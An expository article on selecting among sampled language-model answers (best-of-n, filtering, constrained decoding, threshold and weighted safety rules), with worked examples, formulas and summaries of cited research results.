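# Selecting among sampled answers: best-of-n, filtering, and how far they can constrain a language model

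## What it means to select among sampled answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text, partly at random. It can therefore give many different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. In selection, a developer has the model produce several answers, checks or scores each one, and returns only one that does well. This does not change the model. Developers use selection to get more correct mathematics and code, to improve prose, and to keep unsafe answers from reaching users. The best-known form is best-of-n, where n is the number of answers drawn.

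### Many answers to one prompt

The randomness enters piece by piece. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write in one line:

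p(s₁ … sₖ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₖ | s₁ … sₖ₋₁)

A prompt fixes a probability for every complete answer, and each answer sampled from that distribution is a candidate. How much the candidates differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so every sample is the same and there is nothing to select among.

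Best-of-n needs four ingredients: a prompt, a base model (the language model that supplies the candidates), a number n and a scoring function. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set it out in three steps:

1. Draw n candidates from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Compute a score for each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

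Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the base model answers 408, which is correct, with probability 0.5, 398 with probability 0.3, and 418 with probability 0.2. With n = 4, the draws might be 398, 408, 418 and 398. If the scorer gives 408 a 0.9, 418 a 0.4 and 398 a 0.2, the program returns 408, as it will whenever 408 is among the draws. Four draws miss it only one time in sixteen, so selection raises the success rate from 50% to about 94% without changing the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in the smallest example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, where two outcomes are equally likely and best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten draws.

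For this to work, the correct answer had to be among the candidates and the scorer had to rank it first. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the first condition coverage and the second precision. If the base model never produces 408, no value of n will help.

### What does the scoring

Anyone can look up the right answer to a multiplication problem, but usually a developer has to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true quality of an answer. A proxy can be a pass-or-fail test, which expresses a requirement, or a score, which expresses a preference, and a system may combine the two in several ways.

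A proof checker is the proxy closest to perfect. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, checks every step of a proof mechanically, and whatever passes is a proof of the formal statement. But the formal statement may fail to capture what the mathematician meant. Unit tests leave more room for error. They run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so code can pass them all and still break on an input they don't cover. A wrong or unsafe answer that passes its check is called a false acceptance. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, ran into this difficulty while directing several copies of Claude on one software project, and advised making the tests nearly perfect because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem.

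Where a check of this kind exists, selection can help a great deal. Brown and colleagues had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, attempt real software issues from GitHub. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue, and 56% with 250 attempts and unit tests to identify a successful one. The same tests also graded the result, so the 56% figure shows what selection achieves when the check is correct by definition.

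Most questions have no such check, so developers use proxies that are themselves learned. A classifier estimates the probability that an answer belongs to some class, such as "correct" or "unsafe", and a threshold turns the estimate into a decision. A model acting as judge is a second language model, or another copy of the first, prompted to assess the candidates. Developers can conveniently write the judge's criterion in plain language, but the judge may have the same blind spots as the base model. Majority voting needs no scorer. The program returns the most common final answer, which works for a short answer such as 408 but not for an essay.

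The proxy at the centre of most research on best-of-n is the reward model, which assigns each answer a single number. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so its training data consist of comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the person preferred that answer. To build a reward model, developers commonly take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a number r, and adjust it until r accounts for many thousands of such choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

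P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answers A and B have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that the person would prefer A, and a two-point lead means 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. Since both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, the data also don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. A reward model can therefore rank candidates without establishing whether any of them is good enough, which makes it poorly suited to enforcing a requirement.

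A reward model also inherits the noise and gaps in its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people who compared summaries agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The resulting reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version in 76.4% of cases, but the larger reward model scored it higher in only 62.6%.

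### How selection differs from steering the text

Other ways of constraining a model act before the answer is sampled, by changing the distribution it comes from. A new prompt does this by changing the input, and fine-tuning does it by changing the model's parameters through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, developers train the model to produce answers that earn a high reward-model score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Either method can make a rare good answer common, whereas selection works only if the base model happens to produce one. Selection requires no access to the parameters, and a developer can change the criterion from one prompt to the next, but every use takes more computation because the system generates and scores n answers to deliver one.

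Constrained decoding is more like selection because it also imposes a rule on an unchanged model, though it applies the rule while the answer is being generated. Before each token, a program blocks every token that would make a valid answer impossible, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Companies widely use this to make models produce well-formed data for other software. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's API as an example in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*.

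A two-word example shows a side effect of blocking tokens. Suppose a base model starts its answer with "polar" or "brown" equally often. After "polar", it continues with "bear" 90% of the time and "ice" 10% of the time. After "brown", it continues with "sugar" 90% of the time and "bear" 10% of the time. The developer requires the answer to name an animal.

| Answer | Base model | Discarding whole invalid answers | Blocking word by word |
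|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| polar ice | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| brown bear | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| brown sugar | 45% | 0% | 0% |

A program that discards invalid answers and draws again returns "polar bear" nine times as often as "brown bear", the same ratio as in the base model. Word-by-word blocking makes the two equally common. It allows both first words, since either can lead to an animal, so half of all answers begin with "brown", and "bear" is then the only word allowed next. In the general formula from *AdapTrack* (2025), blocking divides the probability of each valid answer by the share of probability left unblocked at each step. That share varies between answers, and here it is 0.9 after "polar" and 0.1 after "brown".

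The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that produces every five-digit string of zeros and ones with equal probability, under a rule that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule, so each should have probability 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Blocking can also lead to dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule and then have no sensible way to continue.

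Discarding whole answers avoids all this but can take many draws. If a share p of the base model's answers is valid, the program needs 1/p draws on average to find one. That means two draws in the bear example and a million when one answer in a million passes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees success within any fixed number of draws. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the computation needed to get the exact proportions directly is intractable in general (#P-hard), even for a rule as simple as a fixed length. Dang and colleagues, and Lipkin and colleagues, work on a compromise called sequential Monte Carlo. In this method, a program extends a batch of partial answers, weights them to correct for the blocking, and copies the promising ones.

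Plain filtering, where the program returns the first valid answer it finds, preserves the base model's probability ratios between valid answers. Best-of-n changes those ratios by design, because it ranks the candidates. Preserving them may not matter to a developer who wants valid data in a fixed format.

### From summaries to current systems

Three projects at OpenAI developed selection by a learned score. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger of their two models (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Best-of-n was an alternative that required no further training of the base model. They also used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlaps with a human-written reference,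 by raising n and asking people whether the chosen summaries were still improving. The quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to school mathematics. They collected 8,500 word problems, fine-tuned a model on them briefly, and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so faulty reasoning that reached the right answer counted as correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was right. On new problems, the system again drew 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. In a test with the smaller of their two main models, drawing more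 candidates helped up to 400 per problem, and beyond that the success rate began to fall.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that longer fine-tuning made the candidates more alike and lowered the chance that any of the 100 was right. A large base model with a small verifier beat a small base model with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

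Later that year Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied best-of-n to a model that answered questions by browsing the web, with n set to 4, 16 or 64. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The comparison somewhat favors selection, which used 64 attempts per question. Nakano and colleagues list the extra computation as a possible reason for the better result, along with the chance to visit many more websites and judge the findings in hindsight.

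Laboratories have since brought parallel sampling into their main models. *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic on experiments that sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by majority vote, a second copy of Claude, or a learned scoring function. Anthropic later published some benchmark results for the models in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) both with and without such selection. According to the fine print, reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, the additional results came from best-of-n in the strict sense, which means drawing several answers and keeping the one that an internal scoring model rated best.

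OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute, which means spending extra computation on several attempts at once while the user waits. This term covers more than best-of-n, since a system can also merge its attempts into a new answer. OpenAI applies most of GPT-5.5's safety results to Pro as well, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk.

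Developers also select among answers during training, where users don't see it. Huang and colleagues report that developers widely use best-of-n and similar methods in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, whose developers fine-tuned it on answers selected by best-of-n. When selected answers become training data, the proxy's mistakes can affect the model's parameters, not just a single answer.

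### When the scorer is wrong

If a single score in the 17 × 24 example changes, so that the wrong answer 418 gets 0.95, then 418 beats 408. The scorer still ranks 408 above 398, the more common mistake. With one draw, the system is still right half of the time. With four draws it is right 40% of the time, and with sixteen less than 3%, because 418 is then almost certain to be among the candidates and wins whenever it appears. Drawing more answers makes the results worse, even though the model has not changed and the scorer misjudges only one answer in five.

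Huang and colleagues describe the general problem using two functions, the true reward that the developer cares about and the imperfect reward model that the program can compute. They measure the gap between the two as an average over the base model's answers. But best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer rather than an average one, and an answer can score highest because it is good or because its score is wrong. This raises the question of what selection guarantees about the answer it returns when the reward model is imperfect.

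## Requirements, preferences and the rules that combine them

The guarantees that selection provides depend on the rule that turns scores into a choice. Most developers have both requirements, which rule answers out, and preferences, which rank them. Someone building a medical assistant, for instance, wants the most helpful answer among those that contain no dangerous advice. Several rules can combine requirements and preferences. They may return different answers from the same candidates, and they behave very differently when every candidate is bad.

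### The rules

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the candidates for one prompt, q(y) the quality score of an answer, and s(y) its estimated safety, a number from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold t, or a weight (w or λ) that sets how much safety counts.

| Rule | What the program returns | If no candidate qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | the first yᵢ with s(yᵢ) ≥ t | it draws again, or stops and returns nothing |
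| Ranking | the yᵢ with the highest q(yᵢ) | it returns the top-ranked candidate anyway |
| Filtering, then ranking | the yᵢ with the highest q(yᵢ) among those with s(yᵢ) ≥ t | it returns nothing |
| Weighted sum | the yᵢ with the highest q(yᵢ) + w·s(yᵢ) | it returns the highest sum anyway |
| Penalty for a shortfall | the yᵢ with the highest q(yᵢ) − λ·max(0, t − s(yᵢ)) | it returns the highest total anyway |
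| Satisficing | the yᵢ with the highest q(yᵢ) among those that reach a threshold on every other criterion | it returns nothing |
| Majority vote | the most common final answer | it returns the most common answer, right or wrong |

Ranking alone is plain best-of-n, which always has something to return, however bad the candidates are.

Filtering followed by ranking is constrained best-of-n. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses one learned score for quality and another for safety, and lets the program abstain when no candidate passes. A product that abstains still has to show the user something, such as a refusal, a stock message or a referral to a person. A program that instead drops the requirement when no candidate passes fails to enforce it on the prompts where the base model does worst.

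Researchers often write the weighted sum as q(y) − λ·c(y), where the cost c(y) estimates how harmful an answer is, and select the answer with the highest result. They call λ a Lagrange multiplier, after a standard method for maximising one quantity while limiting another. Each unit of cost subtracts λ points from the quality score.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon, who in 1956 described how people pursue a main goal and ask only that everything else be good enough. The rule suits requests such as "the most helpful answer that is also harmless and polite". With a single secondary criterion, it is the same as filtering and then ranking.

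Majority vote only compares the candidates with one another. As n grows, it converges on whichever final answer the base model is most likely to give. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among three samples is right only 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. A developer can require a minimum share of the votes and have the system abstain otherwise, but a large share shows only that the candidates agree.

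### Weights and thresholds

Five candidates show how the rules differ. The last three columns add 2, 3 or 10 times the estimated safety to the quality score.

| Candidate | Quality | Estimated safety | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0.55 | 10.20 | 10.75 | 14.6 |
| B | 8.4 | 0.82 | 10.04 | 10.86 | 16.6 |
| C | 7.9 | 0.97 | 9.84 | 10.81 | 17.6 |
| D | 6.0 | 0.99 | 7.98 | 8.97 | 15.9 |
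| E | 8.8 | 0.40 | 9.60 | 10.00 | 12.8 |

Ranking by quality returns A. Filtering first with a safety threshold of 0.8 leaves B, C and D, and the program returns B. Raising the threshold to 0.95 returns C, and raising it to 0.995 returns nothing. Weights of 2, 3 and 10 return A, B and C, respectively.

A stricter threshold and a larger weight both move the choice from A to C, but their results can differ when the pool changes. Suppose we add a candidate F with quality 14 and estimated safety 0.40, as low as E's. With weight 10, F totals 18.0 and beats C. A threshold of 0.8 excludes F, and would do so even if its quality were 1,000. At weight w, a candidate can make up for a safety deficit of Δ with w·Δ extra points of quality, and no finite weight prevents this unless the quality score has an upper limit.

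A weight is also hard to set. In this pool, B wins only for weights between about 2.6 and 3.3, C wins from about 3.3 to 95, and D wins above 95. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out, a weight of 3 has the effect that 1.5 had before, and the program returns A again. The switch does not affect a threshold on safety, because the threshold does not depend on quality scores.

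Thresholds have a drawback too, because they ignore how far an answer is from the cutoff. With a safety threshold of 0.8, an excellent answer with an estimated safety of 0.79 loses to a poor one at 0.81, even if the safety estimate is too noisy to tell them apart. Extra safety above the threshold doesn't improve an answer's ranking, which is why the program ranks B above C. A weight works better for criteria that are a matter of degree, such as brevity versus detail.

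Google used both in LaMDA, a conversational model with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how a single model wrote the candidate responses and then rated them. After each response, the program appended the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and read off the probability that the model assigned to the desired rating. It discarded responses whose safety rating fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

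3·P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A less interesting response could rank higher if it made more sense, but a response that failed on safety could not be chosen, however interesting it was. Google trained the safety rating on 48,000 turns of dialogue that crowdworkers had labelled against a list of safety objectives.

Crowdworkers then judged responses to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. They rated 88% of the original model's responses safe. The figure rose to 94.6% with filtering, ranking and the associated fine-tuning, and to 95.2% for the final LaMDA, which could also look facts up. The gain can't all be attributed to selection, because Google also used the ratings to pick 800,000 turns of dialogue for further training of the model that wrote the candidates. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in Google's announcement of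 the model, say that safety was still below human level. Having people grade the results was a stronger test than reusing the classifier. But the training labels and the final grades both came from crowdworkers applying the same objectives, so both would have missed any kind of harm that the objectives left out.

The penalty for a shortfall sits between a weight and a threshold. It charges a candidate only for the part of the requirement that it misses. In the five-candidate pool with t = 0.8, any λ above 2.8 returns B, and raising λ further never moves the choice on to C or D, because B pays no penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use this rule for best-of-n in the form

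q(y) − λ·max(0, c(y) − d),

where d is the highest acceptable cost. They prove that a large enough λ makes it behave almost like a threshold. Suppose that quality scores lie between 0 and R and that at least one candidate has a cost of d or less. If λ is at least R/ε, the program never returns an answer whose cost exceeds d by more than ε. The reason is short: a candidate over the limit by more than ε loses more than R points and ends up below zero, while the acceptable candidate pays nothing and stays at zero or above. (If quality scores can run from −R to R, the same argument needs a λ of 2R/ε.)

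The guarantee depends on the upper limit on quality, which caps how much a candidate's quality can make up for missing the requirement. It depends equally on at least one candidate being acceptable. When none is, the program still returns one. With t = 0.995 and λ = 10, it returns C from the example pool, although C misses the requirement. The guarantee also applies only to the cost score, and does not establish that an answer with a low score is safe.

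A threshold also needs a score with a fixed zero point, which training on comparisons alone does not provide. Safe-RLHF, an earlier method for training models under a limit on harm, trains its cost model on both comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels to set this zero point. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because k responses to a prompt supply k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. In a worked example with about five responses, one that people labelled safe receives an unsafe score only because the others were even safer.

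On 1,000 test responses, the older Safe-RLHF cost model marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, while a plain classifier trained on the same data marked 22. Filtering with the cost model would therefore discard about nine in ten safe responses. However, the cost model let through none of the 534 unsafe responses, while the classifier let through 8.

### What a perfect checker guarantees

The simplest rule is to sample from the base model until the checker accepts an answer. If the checker never makes a mistake and each draw has probability p > 0 of meeting the requirement, the returned answer is guaranteed to follow exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the requirement, and the program needs 1/p draws on average.

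To prove the first part, take any answer y that meets the requirement and write π(y) for its probability under the base model. The program returns y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and draw k produces y. Adding up over all k gives

P(the program returns y) = π(y)·[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π(y)/p,

which is the definition of the probability of y given that the requirement holds. For the second part, let T be the average number of draws. The program always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started. So T = 1 + (1 − p)·T, and T = 1/p.

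The filter therefore only removes invalid answers. It cannot favour long or flattering answers, because it never compares two valid ones. It also doesn't improve the valid answers, so if the base model's are mediocre, the program returns a mediocre answer.

Real programs stop after some number n of draws, so the sum above has only n terms, and the program abstains with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among the answers it returns, the proportions remain exact, since cutting the sum short shrinks the probability of every valid answer by the same factor. When p is 1%, finding a valid answer takes 100 draws on average, but a program that stops at 100 abstains 37% of the time. The limit must be at least 459 draws to bring that below 1%.

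The average also hides how much prompts differ. If p is 50% for half of the prompts and 1% for the other half, drawing until one answer passes takes an average of 51 draws per prompt, nearly all of them on the hard half. Estimating from the overall pass rate, which is about a quarter, would give only four.

Ranking the survivors by quality score favours high-scoring answers, so the returned answer no longer follows the exact proportions of the conditioned distribution, but it still meets the requirement. Each survivor is an independent draw from that distribution, so constrained best-of-n with m survivors is the same as ordinary best-of-m on a model that only produces valid answers. On average np candidates survive, so at p = 1% a pool of 100 leaves an average of one, which is too few to rank.

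If the checker makes mistakes, the same proof applies to the answers that pass the check, false acceptances included.

### Every answer, or the average

A limit d on harm can apply to every answer the program returns, so that each has a harm score c(y) ≤ d, or only to the average, so that E[c(y)] ≤ d. With a limit of 0.1, nine answers that score 0 and one that scores 1 meet the limit on the average, but the last answer breaks the limit on each answer. If scores can be negative, as many learned scores can, an exceptionally harmless reply to one user can offset a harmful reply to another under the average limit.

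A weighted sum suits a limit on the average, since a developer can adjust the weight until the average comes out right. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to calculate it. They look for the distribution of answers with the highest average quality whose average cost stays within a budget τ, less a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the base model. For any fixed λ, the best distribution has a simple form:

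probability of y ∝ π(y)·exp((q(y) − λ·c(y))/β).

As λ rises, the average cost under this distribution never increases, so a program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval, using a small set of prompts with several sampled answers to each. Best-of-n then selects by q(y) − λ·c(y) on every prompt. Best-of-n only approximates the distribution in the formula, but in tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, values below the calculated λ exceeded the budget and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The budget holds for the mix of prompts used in the calculation, but average cost could exceed it if a different group of users sends a different mix.

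Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for the stricter kind of limit in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget of 10 and subtracts the amounts that a learned cost model assigns to harmful text. It selects among partial answers as well as finished ones. In the main configuration, it generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, assigns a large fixed penalty to any that have used up the budget, keeps the best quarter and extends those. In one version, a small network called the critic uses the base model's internal state to predict whether a partial answer will finish within budget.

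The comparison included best-of-n with a weighted sum and best-of-n with the budget as a threshold. These are the results for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training:

| Method | Average cost | Answers within budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.33 | 29.5% | 6.15 |
| Best of 500, weighted sum (λ = 5) | −1.27 | 52.2% | 6.04 |
| Best of 500, budget as threshold | 0.42 | 65.7% | 7.78 |
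| InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.0% | 6.81 |

The weighted sum had a lower average cost than the threshold, but it exceeded the budget more often and earned less reward. Ji and colleagues explain that a weighted sum keeps favoring extra safety in answers that are already safe, which lowers quality and does nothing for the answers over the limit. The contrast is only suggestive, because the budget applies to cost accumulated over the whole answer, so the two safety columns measure slightly different things. It recurs with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With that model, the best of 200 answers stayed within budget 85.8% of the time with a weighted sum and 97.8% with a threshold, and InferenceGuard with the critic reached 100%.

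The words "almost surely" in the paper's title come from a theorem. Suppose any breach of the budget counts as an infinite cost. If some way of generating the answer still has a finite total cost, then the best way stays within budget with probability 1. The program only approximates this ideal solution, using a limited search. When the search finds nothing within budget, the program still returns the best answer it has, which is how 9% of Alpaca's answers could exceed the limit. If the program had abstained in those cases, every answer it returned would have been within the limit, at least as the cost model measures it.

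SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, applies its thresholds to average scores. At each token position, the program takes ten likely next tokens and samples continuations to estimate how a finished answer would score on each criterion. It then shifts the probabilities towards the main objective while keeping the expected score on every other criterion above its threshold. Even if the program estimated those expected scores perfectly, it would then draw one particular token, and the finished answer could fall below a threshold. Constrained best-of-n is stricter because it checks the finished answer.

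### Grading with the score that did the selecting

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* sets its threshold for harmlessness by experiment. A reward model scored responses sampled from an open model on a scale from −36 to 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged which ones were harmless. GPT-4 approved more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher, so −12 became the threshold. By this measure, an answer that just qualifies may still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being harmful.

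With that threshold, SITAlign beat a weighted combination of the objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but did worse on harmlessness. The result is therefore an improvement only if −12 is good enough, and GPT-4 was also used to produce the evidence for that.

The evaluation by Ji and colleagues is even closer to circular. They used the same cost model to score InferenceGuard's partial answers, train its critic and decide which answers counted as safe. The 100% safety rate for Beaver shows that the search is very good at finding answers that this cost model accepts. If the cost model rates some unsafe answers as safe, the search will find such answers and the evaluation will count them as safe.

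Chittepu and colleagues used best-of-n to answer 1,024 test prompts with λ set to zero, to the calculated value and to a larger value, then scored the responses in two ways. The first used a separate pair of learned reward and cost models, which scored the responses as highly harmful when λ was zero and much less harmful at the calculated value. The second used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, to rate each response from 1 to 10, and changing λ made almost no difference to these ratings.

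They suggest that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models, and they recommend the learned models for judging whether an answer meets the limit. This may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise steadily with λ in one of the token-by-token methods they tested, so it could detect such a change. Best-of-n may also have partly found answers that the learned cost models score well, with a smaller change in how harmful the answers were. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a human check, which the experiment did not include.

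For each of 80 prompts, Pandit and colleagues drew ten responses from their own safety-trained model, selected one with the shortfall penalty, and had a human expert review it. The expert judged 76 of the 80 selected answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. When the candidates came from a model trained with Safe-RLHF, the figures were 49 and 44. Most of that difference may come from the two base models. The study had no trial of single, unselected answers, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped.

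## How far selection can move a model's behaviour

Selection can only make some of the base model's answers more common and others rarer. How far it can go depends on coverage and selection strength. Coverage is the chance that the pool contains a good answer, and selection strength is how heavily the rule favours the highest-scoring answers. In best-of-n, raising n increases both. But a program that draws 1,000 answers and returns one at random has high coverage and no selection, so its users get the same distribution of answers as they would from the base model.

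### What the pool contains

For a single problem, coverage after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that the base model gives a good answer on one draw. At p = 0.1%, coverage is about 10% after 100 draws, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, using up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage for Gemma-2B, a small open model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000 on a set of competitive programming problems. Coverage for Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The 57% probably includes some lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. The researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but those came from a stronger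 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, working on easier problems.

Coverage of a whole set of problems rises more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests, because the problems differ so much. If p is 10% for one problem and 0.01% for another, 100 draws almost certainly solve the first and have a 1% chance of solving the second. Brown and colleagues found that the curve for most models and tasks roughly follows

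coverage ≈ exp(a·nᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each case. Plotted against the logarithm of n, the curves for models of one family look like the same S shifted sideways.

The eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. The models could still have a small chance of writing a correct program, since an answer with a probability of 0.03% would fail to appear in 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any program, but if the correct one has a probability of one in a trillion, no practical number of attempts is likely to produce it.

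Selection can also fail when the pool contains a correct answer. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best accuracy from majority voting, a reward model or a combination of the two rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Theorists use the word coverage for a related comparison between the base model and a better model we want to imitate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as the share of the better model's answers that are at least M times as likely under that model as under the base model. If this share is large even for M = 1,000, the base model rarely produces what the better model would say, so a few dozen candidates will usually not include it.

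### How hard best-of-n selects

A simple measure of the strength of selection is the win rate, the chance that the answer returned by best-of-n scores higher than a separate single sample from the base model. If no two answers have the same score, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n.

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. For each answer, divide its probability under selection by its probability under the base model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the returned answers, in units called nats, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it takes three steps to work out:

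1. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, every rank is equally likely.
2. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the returned answer's rank is the derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single draw has density 1. Selection therefore multiplies the frequency of answers at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.
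3. The average logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the returned answers, E[log u] = −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 4, selection makes the very best answers four times as common and answers of middling rank half as common.

| n | Win rate against one sample | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 nats |

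A KL divergence of 3.17 nats means that the returned answers are typically about 24 times as likely under selection as under the base model (e^3.17 ≈ 24). Each fourfold increase in n requires four times the compute. It raises the KL divergence by roughly as much as the previous increase did, but raises the win rate by less.

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. For years researchers had treated it as the exact value, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts. The formula is not always exact because the derivation above assumes that each answer has a negligible probability, which is not true of an answer such as "Paris".

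In their proof, Beirami and colleagues lay the answers end to end along the line from 0 to 1, in order of score, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Best-of-n returns the answer on the stretch from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Each stretch is one answer, so selection multiplies its probability by a single factor. The smooth calculation instead uses a factor that rises along the stretch, and the single factor is its average. Averaging cannot raise the KL divergence, because the amount lost on each stretch is itself a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, which cannot be negative.

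In their example of two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time when n is large. That answer's probability approaches one, double its original one half, so the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps rising without limit. The win rate against a single sample levels off at 0.75, because the single sample is also the better answer half of the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

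The formula overestimates more when the model is more likely to repeat an answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ of one in a million and n = 64, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula is practically exact for long, varied answers. Beirami and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?", and the formula was far too high even at n ≈ 20. Earlier papers that plotted quality against the formula therefore sometimes made best-of-n look worse than it was, but never better.

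### What "near-optimal" means

Researchers often describe best-of-n as near-optimal, meaning that its average score is almost the highest possible for the same KL divergence from the base model. The optimal distribution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the score. This is the form that Chittepu and colleagues use, minus their cost term. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution.

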